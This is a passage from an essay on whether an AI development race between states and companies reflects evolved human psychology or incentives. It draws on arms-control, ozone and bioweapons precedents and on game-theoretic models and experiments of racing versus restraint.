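The Montreal Protocol was a fairly easy test of cooperation, though. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost about $21 billion and bring Americans more than a trillion dollars in long-run benefits, even if no other country made cuts. A country in that position doesn't have to trust any other. The treaty shows that people can act together against an invisible, slow and worldwide danger, but it is little evidence of how rivals behave when each would gain by cheating.

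### Kennedy's forecast

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because a state that has them gains power over states that don't. On 21 March 1963, five months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then raised the upper figure to 25 for some point in the 1970s (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). Part of his reasoning resembled the fatalist's. He said that human history had been "a good deal more war than peace" and that no people likes to accept defeat. But he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he qualified his forecast with "unless we are successful".

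Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Five years after Kennedy spoke, governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for signature. The five recognised nuclear states promised not to spread the weapons, and the other members, now 186, promised not to develop them (Taipei Times, 2024). Israel, India and Pakistan built bombs without ever signing the treaty, and North Korea signed it, withdrew and built them too.

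The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was not enough by itself to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an extract from an article by Carl Robichaud, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out, and verification was weak. When India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the US Central Intelligence Agency thought that ten more countries had both the means and the motive to build one.

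Governments then tightened controls on the spread of nuclear weapons in a loosely coordinated way. The United States renewed its promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia that did not have nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Countries that exported nuclear equipment drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under international safeguards, meaning inspections and accounts to show that nobody was diverting material to weapons. Membership of the treaty grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975.

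Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly since 1974. By the end of that year, seven countries had built or tested a nuclear device, about one every four years since 1945. Only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have joined them in the half century since, about one every 17 years, and South Africa later gave up its weapons.

The gap between nine and 25 overstates how much credit the treaty and its enforcement deserve, since Kennedy may have guessed too high. Many countries have also never wanted a bomb, which is expensive and makes the neighbours nervous. Better evidence comes from countries that could have gone further but stopped. According to NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*, South Africa destroyed a small arsenal in order to join the treaty, and Brazil and Argentina abandoned their programmes before accepting binding limits. Asterisk's *The Puzzle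 of Non-Proliferation*, the original version of Robichaud's article, estimates that about two dozen countries keep some capacity to build a bomb as a hedge. Those countries have continued to choose not to build one.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also handed over the Soviet warheads left on their soil, in exchange for economic help and assurances about their security. Russia, one of the powers that had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine might never have been able to use the warheads, because Moscow controlled the launch codes, but the next country offered such a bargain will remember that the assurances did not protect Ukraine.

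The regime has other weaknesses. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, and SIPRI (2026), the yearbook summary of a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the attacks ended continuous international monitoring there. The treaty is also unequal, since it demands the most from states without nuclear weapons.

### Limits between the two largest arsenals

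The United States and Russia have also limited their own arsenals, which is closer to what leading AI powers would have to do. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that it had 12,187 in January 2026. Some of the fall came from scrapping weapons that neither side needed after the cold war, but treaties also set ceilings and let each side verify the other's compliance.

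The last of them was New START, signed in 2010. Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* gives the treaty's limits as 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers on each side. Inspectors visited each other's bases until the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits.

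New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep observing the limits informally for a year, but the United States never formally replied. President Trump said he wanted a better treaty. American officials complained that the old one left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. China answered that the two larger powers should cut first. Six days after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

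In November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement laid out no steps towards limits, but Xi Jinping's own remarks left out China's usual demand that the others make deep cuts before it will talk. An analyst quoted by Cole in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026) thought that China had avoided committing itself to three-way negotiations it considers unfair. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control treaties, notes that the five recognised nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

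This is a serious failure, and it weakens any easy optimism about coordination on AI. SIPRI expects the long fall in warhead numbers to reverse. The 2026 review conference of the NPT was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. The talks broke down over Ukraine, American arms sales to Taiwan, and a shift from two large arsenals to three. A change in human nature can hardly explain the failure in February. Two countries with roughly equal arsenals can agree on equal limits, but China's arsenal is much smaller and growing, so nobody agrees on what limits would be fair for all three. Equal ceilings would let China build up, while freezing the present numbers would lock in its inferiority.

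### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons. It now has 190 parties. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused may hold a veto there.

The United States had already given up its own biological weapons programme in 1969, when President Nixon judged that a country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then enlarged its programme. From the 1970s, a network called Biopreparat, disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business, employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin finally admitted in 1992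 that the military was responsible.

Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat who moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had really stopped developing biological weapons. They had no way to check, and a rival's vaccine plant would look much the same from outside as its weapons plant. Their distrust could have arisen without any tribal bias.

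Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violators and expose drug companies' secrets. SIPRI reports that talks on strengthening the convention deadlocked again in 2025, and that the United States has invited other countries to join an effort to monitor compliance using AI.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a useful comparison because it covers a similar kind of weapon and does have inspectors. In 2023 they finished verifying the destruction of every declared stockpile in the world. Syria joined in 2013, and its programme appeared to be gone by 2016, but investigators found that Syria had kept part of it and had used chemical weapons several times from 2014 onwards. Inspectors are much better at counting the weapons a government declares than at finding the ones it hides. Even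 so, they left the world with far fewer chemical weapons and established who had cheated.

### Edited babies

Scientists and national laws have done more than treaties to restrain heritable genome editing. Editing an embryo's DNA changes nearly every cell of the resulting child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit the change. A survey of national policies published in 2020 found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and no country that explicitly allowed it.

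In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5* so that they would resist HIV. Their father carried the virus, but clinics already had a safe way to keep him from passing it on, so the girls ran the risks of editing for little benefit. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China, which had only had guidelines against the practice, later made it a crime. Nobody else announced such a birth in the next few years.

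The rule thus survived being broken, unlike many norms, but it was easy to keep. Most couples who fear passing on a disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, and armies have no interest in edited babies. He Jiankui's colleagues and the authorities also learned what he had done largely because he wanted to be famous for it, and a more discreet scientist might have gone unnoticed. The temptation to break the rule may also be growing, as American start-ups raised money in 2025 for research on editing embryos.

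### Technologies that nobody built

People also leave technologies alone without a treaty or other formal agreement. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people who fear a world-ending machine should at least consider not building it, instead of hurrying to build a safer one first. She considers this option obvious, and ordinary enough to happen in the real world.

AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, collects precedents in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. These are cases in which somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, names three that the group had studied in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which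 researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Other candidates have included nanotechnology, airships and the genetic engineering of people.

The most tempting technology that states have held back from is geoengineering, which usually means cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates its value at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century and attributes the restraint partly to scientists' opposition. In 2024, Harvard researchers gave up a small outdoor experiment after years of such objections.

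That figure is the value to the whole world, and no company or government could collect more than a small part of it. A billion dollars for one company is a stronger incentive than a trillion dollars spread over eight billion people. AI developers hope to keep a good share of the value they create, so geoengineering is probably a weaker precedent than its total value suggests.

Another limitation is that AI Impacts searched for tempting technologies that people resisted, so its list can show that resistance happens but not how often. Estimating that would also require a list of equally tempting technologies that people went ahead with, which would surely be long. In one respect, however, restraint was harder in these cases than it would be with AI, because the definition counts only harms that fall on others, whereas AI developers would share in the worst harms.

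A different objection from critics of slowing down AI is that technological progress has done so much for humanity that anyone who wants to stop a technology should have to meet a very high standard. They also say that many of the arguments offered would have stopped harmless inventions too. Some add that if chips keep improving during a pause, AI could advance in a sudden jump when the pause ends. The objection about progress has force for some of the technologies listed. Human challenge trials might have brought forward Covid-19 vaccines, in which case people died because the trials were held back. But both the objection about progress and the one about a sudden jump concern whether restraint is wise, and presuppose that people are capable of it.

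### Two failures that came from circumstances

Governments signed their first climate treaty in 1992, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has left the agreement twice. There has been some progress, mostly because the price of solar power fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, and projections of warming are lower than before the agreement.

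Many of the same governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the first climate treaty within a few years of each other, but ozone depletion was the easier problem. CFCs came from a small number of factories and had affordable replacements, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. The climate treaties also lacked the trade measures that made it costly for countries to stay outside the Montreal Protocol.

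Land mines are a clearer example, because the same countries changed their policy on the same weapon. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, had given up anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty. Their withdrawals from it took effect between December 2025 and February 2026, and SIPRI attributes them to the war in Ukraine. Lithuania had earlier become the first state to leave a humanitarian arms treaty when it quit the ban on cluster munitions. SIPRI adds that many states now avoid limits and openness about their weapons because they believe these could help an adversary. The increased danger from Russia can explain why these countries joined the mine treaty and later left it, but evolved psychology cannot.

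### What separates success from failure

Six conditions come up repeatedly, though none applies in every case: few actors, violations that others can see, substitutes, payments to those who would lose by agreeing, low military value, and a scare shared by all.

Having few actors helped with CFCs and nuclear exports, but it doesn't explain every case. Thousands of laboratories could edit a human embryo, and the norm against creating babies this way has mostly held, while the Soviet Union alone was enough to undermine the biological weapons ban. Whether outsiders can detect violations seems to matter more. Air samples exposed the makers of CFC-11, but for more than a decade nobody outside could prove what Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, was doing. Detection is still not sufficient, since anyone can estimate a country's carbon emissions from the fuel it burns, and states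 have not brought those emissions under control.

Nearly every success involved a substitute, if we count an ally's protection as a substitute for a state's own nuclear weapons and Nixon's nuclear arsenal as a substitute for biological weapons. Payments also recur, in the ozone fund and in the help Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan received. Restraint was easier for CFCs and edited embryos because they had little military value. The NPT shows that states can also hold back a technology with high military value, though the treaty worked best for states that had an ally to defend them.

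Each of these agreements followed a timely scare. The ozone hole was reported two years before the Montreal Protocol, the Cuban missile crisis came less than a year before Kennedy's test ban, and India tested a nuclear device before exporting countries agreed on controls. In each case, people were alarmed before the worst had happened. Fear can also weaken restraint when people fear a rival, as it did for Russia's neighbours.

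These six conditions are a reasonable guide to what negotiators should try to arrange, but nobody can use them to calculate the odds of an agreement on AI. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives 64 possible combinations, and there are only eight treaties or norms here to compare. Several involve the same two superpowers, so they are not independent. Anyone who already knows how a case ended will also be tempted to find conditions that fit the outcome, and famous successes get studied more than talks that failed with little notice.

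Negotiators arranged many of the conditions that helped states hold back technologies in the past. Governments created the ozone fund, and nuclear exporters kept the number of nuclear states down partly by restricting what they sold. Deadlines can even lead companies to invent substitutes for a restricted technology.

### How AI compares

| Condition | AI today | Compared with the precedents |
|---|---|---|
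| Few actors | A few companies can train leading systems, on chips from very few makers, but published weights spread | Easier for future leading systems, harder for models already released |
| Visible violations | Large data centres are hard to hide, but what their chips are computing is not visible from outside | Easier than germ weapons, harder than CFCs or nuclear tests |
| Substitutes | Less capable or more specialised AI offers many of the benefits, but not a lead over rivals | Harder than CFCs |
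| Side payments | Members could share chips, models or profits | Possibly easier, because there is so much to share, but untried |
| Military value | High, and hard to judge in advance | Harder than CFCs and embryos, similar to nuclear weapons |
| Shared fright | Many people are worried, but no single event has alarmed governments as the ozone hole did | Harder so far |

Coordination on AI is also harder because international agreements take a long time. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and 23 between Hiroshima and the NPT. Software also spreads more easily than uranium, which someone has to mine, enrich and move past inspectors.

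Nuclear arms control is the most common comparison, and it offers two precedents. Stopping AI from spreading to more countries would resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leading states kept their weapons and restrained everyone else. Limiting the most advanced systems would require the leading states to restrain themselves, as the United States and Russia did in a series of agreed limits on their nuclear arsenals. Those limits held between enemies for decades, with interruptions. But both sides could already destroy each other when they agreed to them, so neither gave up a chance of winning. Leaders who think superintelligence would let them win are not yet in that position. Before one of them tries to finish the race, they would have to be persuaded that no one can win it.

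## Is the AI race a failure of minds or of incentives?

A leader free of every bias might still refuse to be the first to stop. If so, removing tribalism and impatience would leave the AI race much as it is, and fatalists are wrong to blame evolved psychology. The simplest test is to work out whether developers would still race if they reasoned perfectly and wanted only the best result for themselves.

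### Two developers without biases

Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing, with invented payoffs. If both choose restraint, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Whatever the other does, a developer gets 1 more by racing than by restraint, so both race and each gets 1 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither developer has made a mistake.

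Now suppose that if one or both developers race, there is a chance p of a disaster in which each loses 10. The average loss is then 10p for each developer, including one that held back.

| Your result | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | 3 | −10p |
| You race | 4 − 10p | 1 − 10p |

A developer whose rival restrains now does better by racing only if 4 − 10p is more than 3, which means p is below 0.1. If the rival races, racing is still better by 1, however large p is. So when p is above 0.1, each developer does best by doing what the other does, and the game has become a stag hunt.

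The right choice then depends on q, a developer's confidence that the other will restrain. Restraint brings 3q − 10p(1 − q) on average. Racing brings (4 − 10p)q + (1 − 10p)(1 − q), which simplifies to 3q + 1 − 10p. Restraint is at least as good when 10pq is at least 1, or

q ≥ 1/(10p).

If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, a developer should hold back when it is at least 50 per cent confident that its rival will too. If the chance is 40 per cent, it needs to be only 25 per cent confident.

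So perfectly rational developers race in some of these games and can hold back in others. Developers have to estimate p and q, and psychology can bias their estimates. A developer that wants to believe its system is safe will put p too low, and one that assumes the worst of foreigners will put q too low. But unbiased people can also disagree about p. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of control. With the payoffs above, these researchers would be split over which game the developers are playing.

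### Many rivals, unequal rivals and cheats

The example has only two players. With more, a developer has to trust all its rivals. If it is 90 per cent sure of each rival separately, it is 81 per cent sure of two but only 48 per cent sure of seven, which is too little when p is 0.2. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar effect in an economic model of firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Once the number of firms passes a critical point, they all race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

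Losing may also be much worse than the example assumes. Suppose a developer left behind by a lone racer loses 5 instead of breaking even. The threshold stays at p = 0.1, because it depends only on what a developer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. But at p = 0.2, the confidence a developer needs that its rival will hold back rises from 50 to 86 per cent. A government that sees second place as subjugation will therefore ask for much stronger assurance, even if it fears the disaster as much as anyone.

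Rivals are also rarely equally capable, and in a model by Roussel and colleagues, the state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe is measured against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. If the two states are equally capable in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, a mutual pause becomes stable once the harm reaches about 1.6. If the leader instead has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both race, it would join a pause at a harm of about 0.4, but the laggard would join only above about 2.8, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up.

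These numbers look encouraging, since most people would say that human extinction is far more than 2.8 times as bad as winning is good. But a state that "pauses" in this model can still finish first, and do so safely. The model's moratorium is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, which would require more of states.

The possibility of cheating lowers q, which is the chance that the rival actually restrains itself, not the chance that it signs an agreement. Distrusting a promise that nobody can check is therefore not necessarily a bias.

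### Races among the rational

In the best-known model of the AI race, every player is rational. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

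If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the risk of disaster works out at

1 − μ/(e × n),

or zero if that is negative. Take μ = 1. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) then run a 50 per cent risk, and five run an 80 per cent risk. If the two teams dislike each other half as much, the risk falls to zero. More knowledge can make things worse. When two bitter enemies know both teams' capabilities, the risk rises to 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead.

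Evolved psychology could enter this model through enmity, which has a large effect. If tribal feeling makes Americans and Chinese dread each other's success too much, they will take too many risks. But enmity may also reflect a fair estimate of what the winner would do to the loser, and the model does not distinguish the two cases. Also, no team in the model can choose not to build. The finding about information does not count against inspections, because they reveal what a rival is doing as well as what it could do.

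Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, go further and remove reasoning altogether. Their players are simulated developers that tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most. Developers who skip safety precautions work s times as fast (s here means speed) but risk a setback that wipes out their gains, with probability p. In a short race for a large prize, everyone is better off if all play safe when

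p > 1 − 1/s,

but safe development spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 comes from how the prize is divided. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets half against another unsafe one and the whole prize against a safe one, so its total is three times as large. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, the population drifts into unsafe development although everyone would gain from safety. Below 33 per cent, everyone is better off with faster, unsafe development, and a rule against it would do harm. A later review of these models, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), therefore warns that punishing every unsafe developer regardless of conditions can lead to over-regulation.

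When the race is long and each step brings a large reward by itself, safe strategies come to dominate across a much wider range of risks. The simulated developers have the same "minds" in long and short races, so the difference comes entirely from the race's length and rewards.

Incentives are therefore enough to produce a race, so the existence of a race doesn't prove that human minds are defective. Minds may still play a part in the actual race, because the models show what rational actors would do given particular payoffs, and people may misjudge the payoffs they face.

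### Is AI a lasting prisoner's dilemma?

Some people accept that incentives drive the race and are more pessimistic for that reason, since incentives may be harder to change than beliefs. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that most global problems start as prisoner's dilemmas and turn into stag hunts. Overfishing, for example, is profitable until the fish run out, and the shrinking catch then makes a quota attractive to everyone. This change happens because the reward for cheating shrinks, the players meet repeatedly, and everybody can see the damage. The essay argues that none of these conditions holds for AI, because using a model doesn't deplete it, whoever gets to AGI first may win for good, and one developer can't see how far ahead or how careless another is.

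Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes a similar view of treaties. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, quotes his argument that governments which took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind permanently. He thinks any agreement would then be unstable because a party could too easily break out of it. The post also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who says that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build the bomb without using it, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. He argues that deterrence fails for superintelligence unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

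The reply is that a prize worth 4 must be a prize the racer can keep. If whoever builds the system may lose control of it, the value of racing alone falls, and at some point it drops below the value of mutual restraint. The LessWrong post calculates where. Let W be the value of winning and D the size of the loss from a disaster, with no gain or loss if nobody builds. Racing against a rival that holds back is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when

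p > W/(W + D).

Ash's 50 per cent threshold is correct only if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. *Why AGI is not like climate change* concedes, under the heading "escape hatch", that the game stays a prisoner's dilemma only while both players believe they can race and win, and that better evidence about the risk could change that belief.

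Other papers arrive at a stag hunt through different arguments. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a "trust dilemma" and argue that the assumptions used to justify it also make it extremely dangerous. For instance, if superintelligence would bring decisive military power, a rival has good reason to go to war to prevent it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first. Their model assumes that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI, so it tests agreements to proceed more slowly and safely, not agreements to stop. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, starts from a game in which the United States and China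 each do best by sabotaging the other. In his analysis, repeated play and the option of a first strike make matters worse, and conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that both countries share.

These authors chose their own payoffs, and anyone can produce a stag hunt by assuming a large enough disaster. They show only that if leaders come to believe the danger is above the threshold, restraint by both sides is a stable outcome for purely selfish states. Racing by both sides is also stable, and the pessimists' best argument starts from that fact.

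### When the danger cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a disaster shared by everyone deters nobody once a race is under way. In the worked example, a player whose rival is racing faces the loss of 10p whether or not it races too, so the loss doesn't affect its choice. Tan finds that under some conditions, which he calls the "suicide region", rational players deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it, and that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He also predicts that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

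This is correct for a player who is certain the rival will go ahead. Tan makes this point when he distinguishes his model from that of Abraham and colleagues, who study the choice before a race begins. If there is any real chance the rival will stop, the disaster no longer cancels out, and a large enough p makes restraint the better choice again.

The cancellation also requires that a second racer add nothing to the danger. Suppose one racer creates a 20 per cent chance of disaster and two racers, each hurrying because of the other, create a 35 per cent chance. A developer that stays out expects −2, and one that joins expects 1 − 3.5, or −2.5, so it should stay out even though its rival is racing. In this example, joining is worse than staying out once the second racer adds more than ten percentage points to the risk. Whether a second racer would add that much in reality is unknown, but Armstrong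 and colleagues' model, in which teams cut corners to keep up, suggests that the increase could be large.

Tan doesn't regard the outcome as inevitable. He proposes liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the prize. In the worked example, if a lone racer had to hand over just 1 of its 4 units, it would get 3 − 10p and its rival would get 1 − 10p. For any p above zero, restraint would then be better than racing if the rival restrains, and no worse if the rival races. But the agreement would be hard to enforce, since a state with a controllable superintelligence might refuse to share.

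Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, instead question how much winning the race is worth. They begin with almost the same payoffs as the worked example, then lower the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead in AI may not bring domination. A rival could steal the model, or sabotage or attack the data centre. A developer then gains nothing by racing against one that holds back. But if the other races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it would race if it had the slightest doubt that its rival would hold back. Their case for restraint therefore depends more on another claim, that a country's own choice affects what its rival does. If racing makes the rival race, a government can't estimate q as if it were independent of its own choice.

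### What people do in a race

Only a few researchers have studied how people behave in a simulated AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of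 the game, and it was proportionally lower for those who chose Unsafe less often.

The two researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people who like taking risks would choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction came true. People did choose Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent version, which the researchers added later.

In the 90 per cent version, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each over nine rounds, the expected length of a race. Two who always choose Unsafe earn 68 each but have a nine in ten chance of losing it, for an average of about 7. Among the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han analyse, rational players should start with Unsafe in the 60 per cent version and play Safe in the 90 per cent version. Real players made no such distinction and often chose Unsafe in both, even though the incentives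 in the 90 per cent version favoured safety.

The researchers' explanation is that players reacted to each other. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival had done so. In a stricter analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was weaker and just missed statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only under certain conditions, and that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

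The setback also hit only the winner, so one participant's recklessness could not ruin another. That is more like a product recall than the loss of control over a superintelligence. An experiment with a disaster that hit every participant would test the worked example directly and be cheap to run.

Role-playing exercises are closer to real politics but allow less control over the conditions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, in which participants act as governments and companies developing AI. The organisers concluded that races are destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depends on international cooperation. These conclusions are the impressions of experienced facilitators, and there was no comparison group.

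### Deadlock without bad psychology

In 2026 Chatham House, a research institute in London, published an assessment of cooperation on AI that is nearly as bleak as the fatalist's but hardly mentions human nature. The institute calls cooperation "near impossible" at present and expects a lasting system of rules, if one comes, to follow a crisis in which doing nothing is visibly worse than coordinating.

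Its main reason is the position of the two leading powers. The United States has many of the largest AI companies and sees no gain in tying them to an international agreement when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its models' weights and training methods. International institutions are too weak to overcome this. The United Nations works by consensus, which tends to limit agreements to what the least willing member will accept, and spending cuts have left it further behind the technology.

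The third obstacle is the power of private companies. The European Union set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI Act, while the largest cloud companies were expected to invest $527 billion in 2026. Regulators mostly lack the computers and staff to test leading models, so they have to rely on what developers choose to show them. Chatham House adds that countries increasingly disagree about basic facts, which makes it hard to agree on how large a risk is.

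All of these obstacles can change without any change in human minds. A government can hire engineers, buy computers or decide that a treaty serves its industry. The diagnosis is therefore different from the fatalist claim, though it may be little comfort to someone who expects superintelligence within a few years. The prediction about a crisis also fits the history of arms control and the ozone layer, where a scare usually came before agreement. It conflicts with Tan's forecast that warning disasters will not slow the race. In the worked example, a warning that both sides witness would raise their estimates of p, and each would know that the other's estimate had risen, so q could rise as well. Tan would be right if each side had already stopped expecting the other to cooperate.

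### Did rivalry between states evolve?

In *The evolution of offensive realism* (2016), the political scientists Dominic Johnson and Bradley Thayer offer an evolutionary explanation for how great powers behave. They start from John Mearsheimer's theory that great powers seek as much power as they can because no authority above them will protect them. Johnson and Thayer argue that human ancestors also lived without a higher authority, and that natural selection favoured those who relied on themselves, sought dominance and feared outsiders. Leaders inherit these dispositions, so they would tend to behave as Mearsheimer describes even where their situation did not force them to.

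If that is right, the payoffs in a race are partly psychological. A leader who enjoys dominance will value winning for more than the safety it brings the country, and one who fears outsiders will underestimate q. Both errors make racing more likely.

Mearsheimer's own theory is the most awkward reply because it explains the same behaviour without the biology. He assumes that states want to survive, can hurt each other and cannot be sure of each other's intentions. As in the worked example, rational actors in that position may compete even if none of them likes power for its own sake. So competition between states is evidence for evolved rivalry only if they compete more than their situation warrants, and nobody has a good measure of that. Duncan Bell and Paul MacDonald raised a different objection in a 2001 reply to an earlier article by Thayer. They doubted that sociobiology, the study of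 the biological basis of social behaviour, was solid enough to support a theory of international politics.

In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Kenneth Waltz objected to explaining war by human nature, arguing that if human nature caused the war of 1914, it must also have caused the peace of 1910. Johnson and Thayer could answer that evolved dispositions respond to circumstances, so that fear of outsiders grows when outsiders look threatening. This answer is plausible and makes their theory more believable, but it also removes most of the theory's support for fatalism, because governments can try to change the circumstances that cause the fear.

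### How pessimism can come true

Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, so each developer will hold back only if it is at least 50 per cent sure the other will too. Both are 60 per cent sure, so both hold back and each gets a payoff of 3. Then they read a series of articles claiming that human nature makes restraint impossible, and their confidence falls to 40 per cent. Both now race, and each has an expected payoff of −1. The articles seem to have been right, even though neither the technology nor anybody's character has changed.

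Pessimism does this harm only above the threshold. In a true prisoner's dilemma, selfish players race whatever they think of each other, so pessimism adds no harm. Optimism without evidence is also risky, because a developer that trusts a rival who then races is worse off than if it had raced too, and much worse off if losing is itself a catastrophe. But a claim that lowers q without good grounds can cause the failure it predicts, and the claim that evolution rules out cooperation would be such a claim.

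Real people seem more sensitive to q than selfish players would be. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token put in the common pool paid every member 0.4 of a token, so a selfish player would contribute nothing, whatever the others did. The students stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest. About half gave more when the others gave more, and 30 per cent gave nothing in any case. A pessimistic forecast is enough to stop people in the first category from cooperating, even when cooperating would never have earned them more money. It makes no difference to those who never contribute, which is one reason agreements need enforcement as well as trust.

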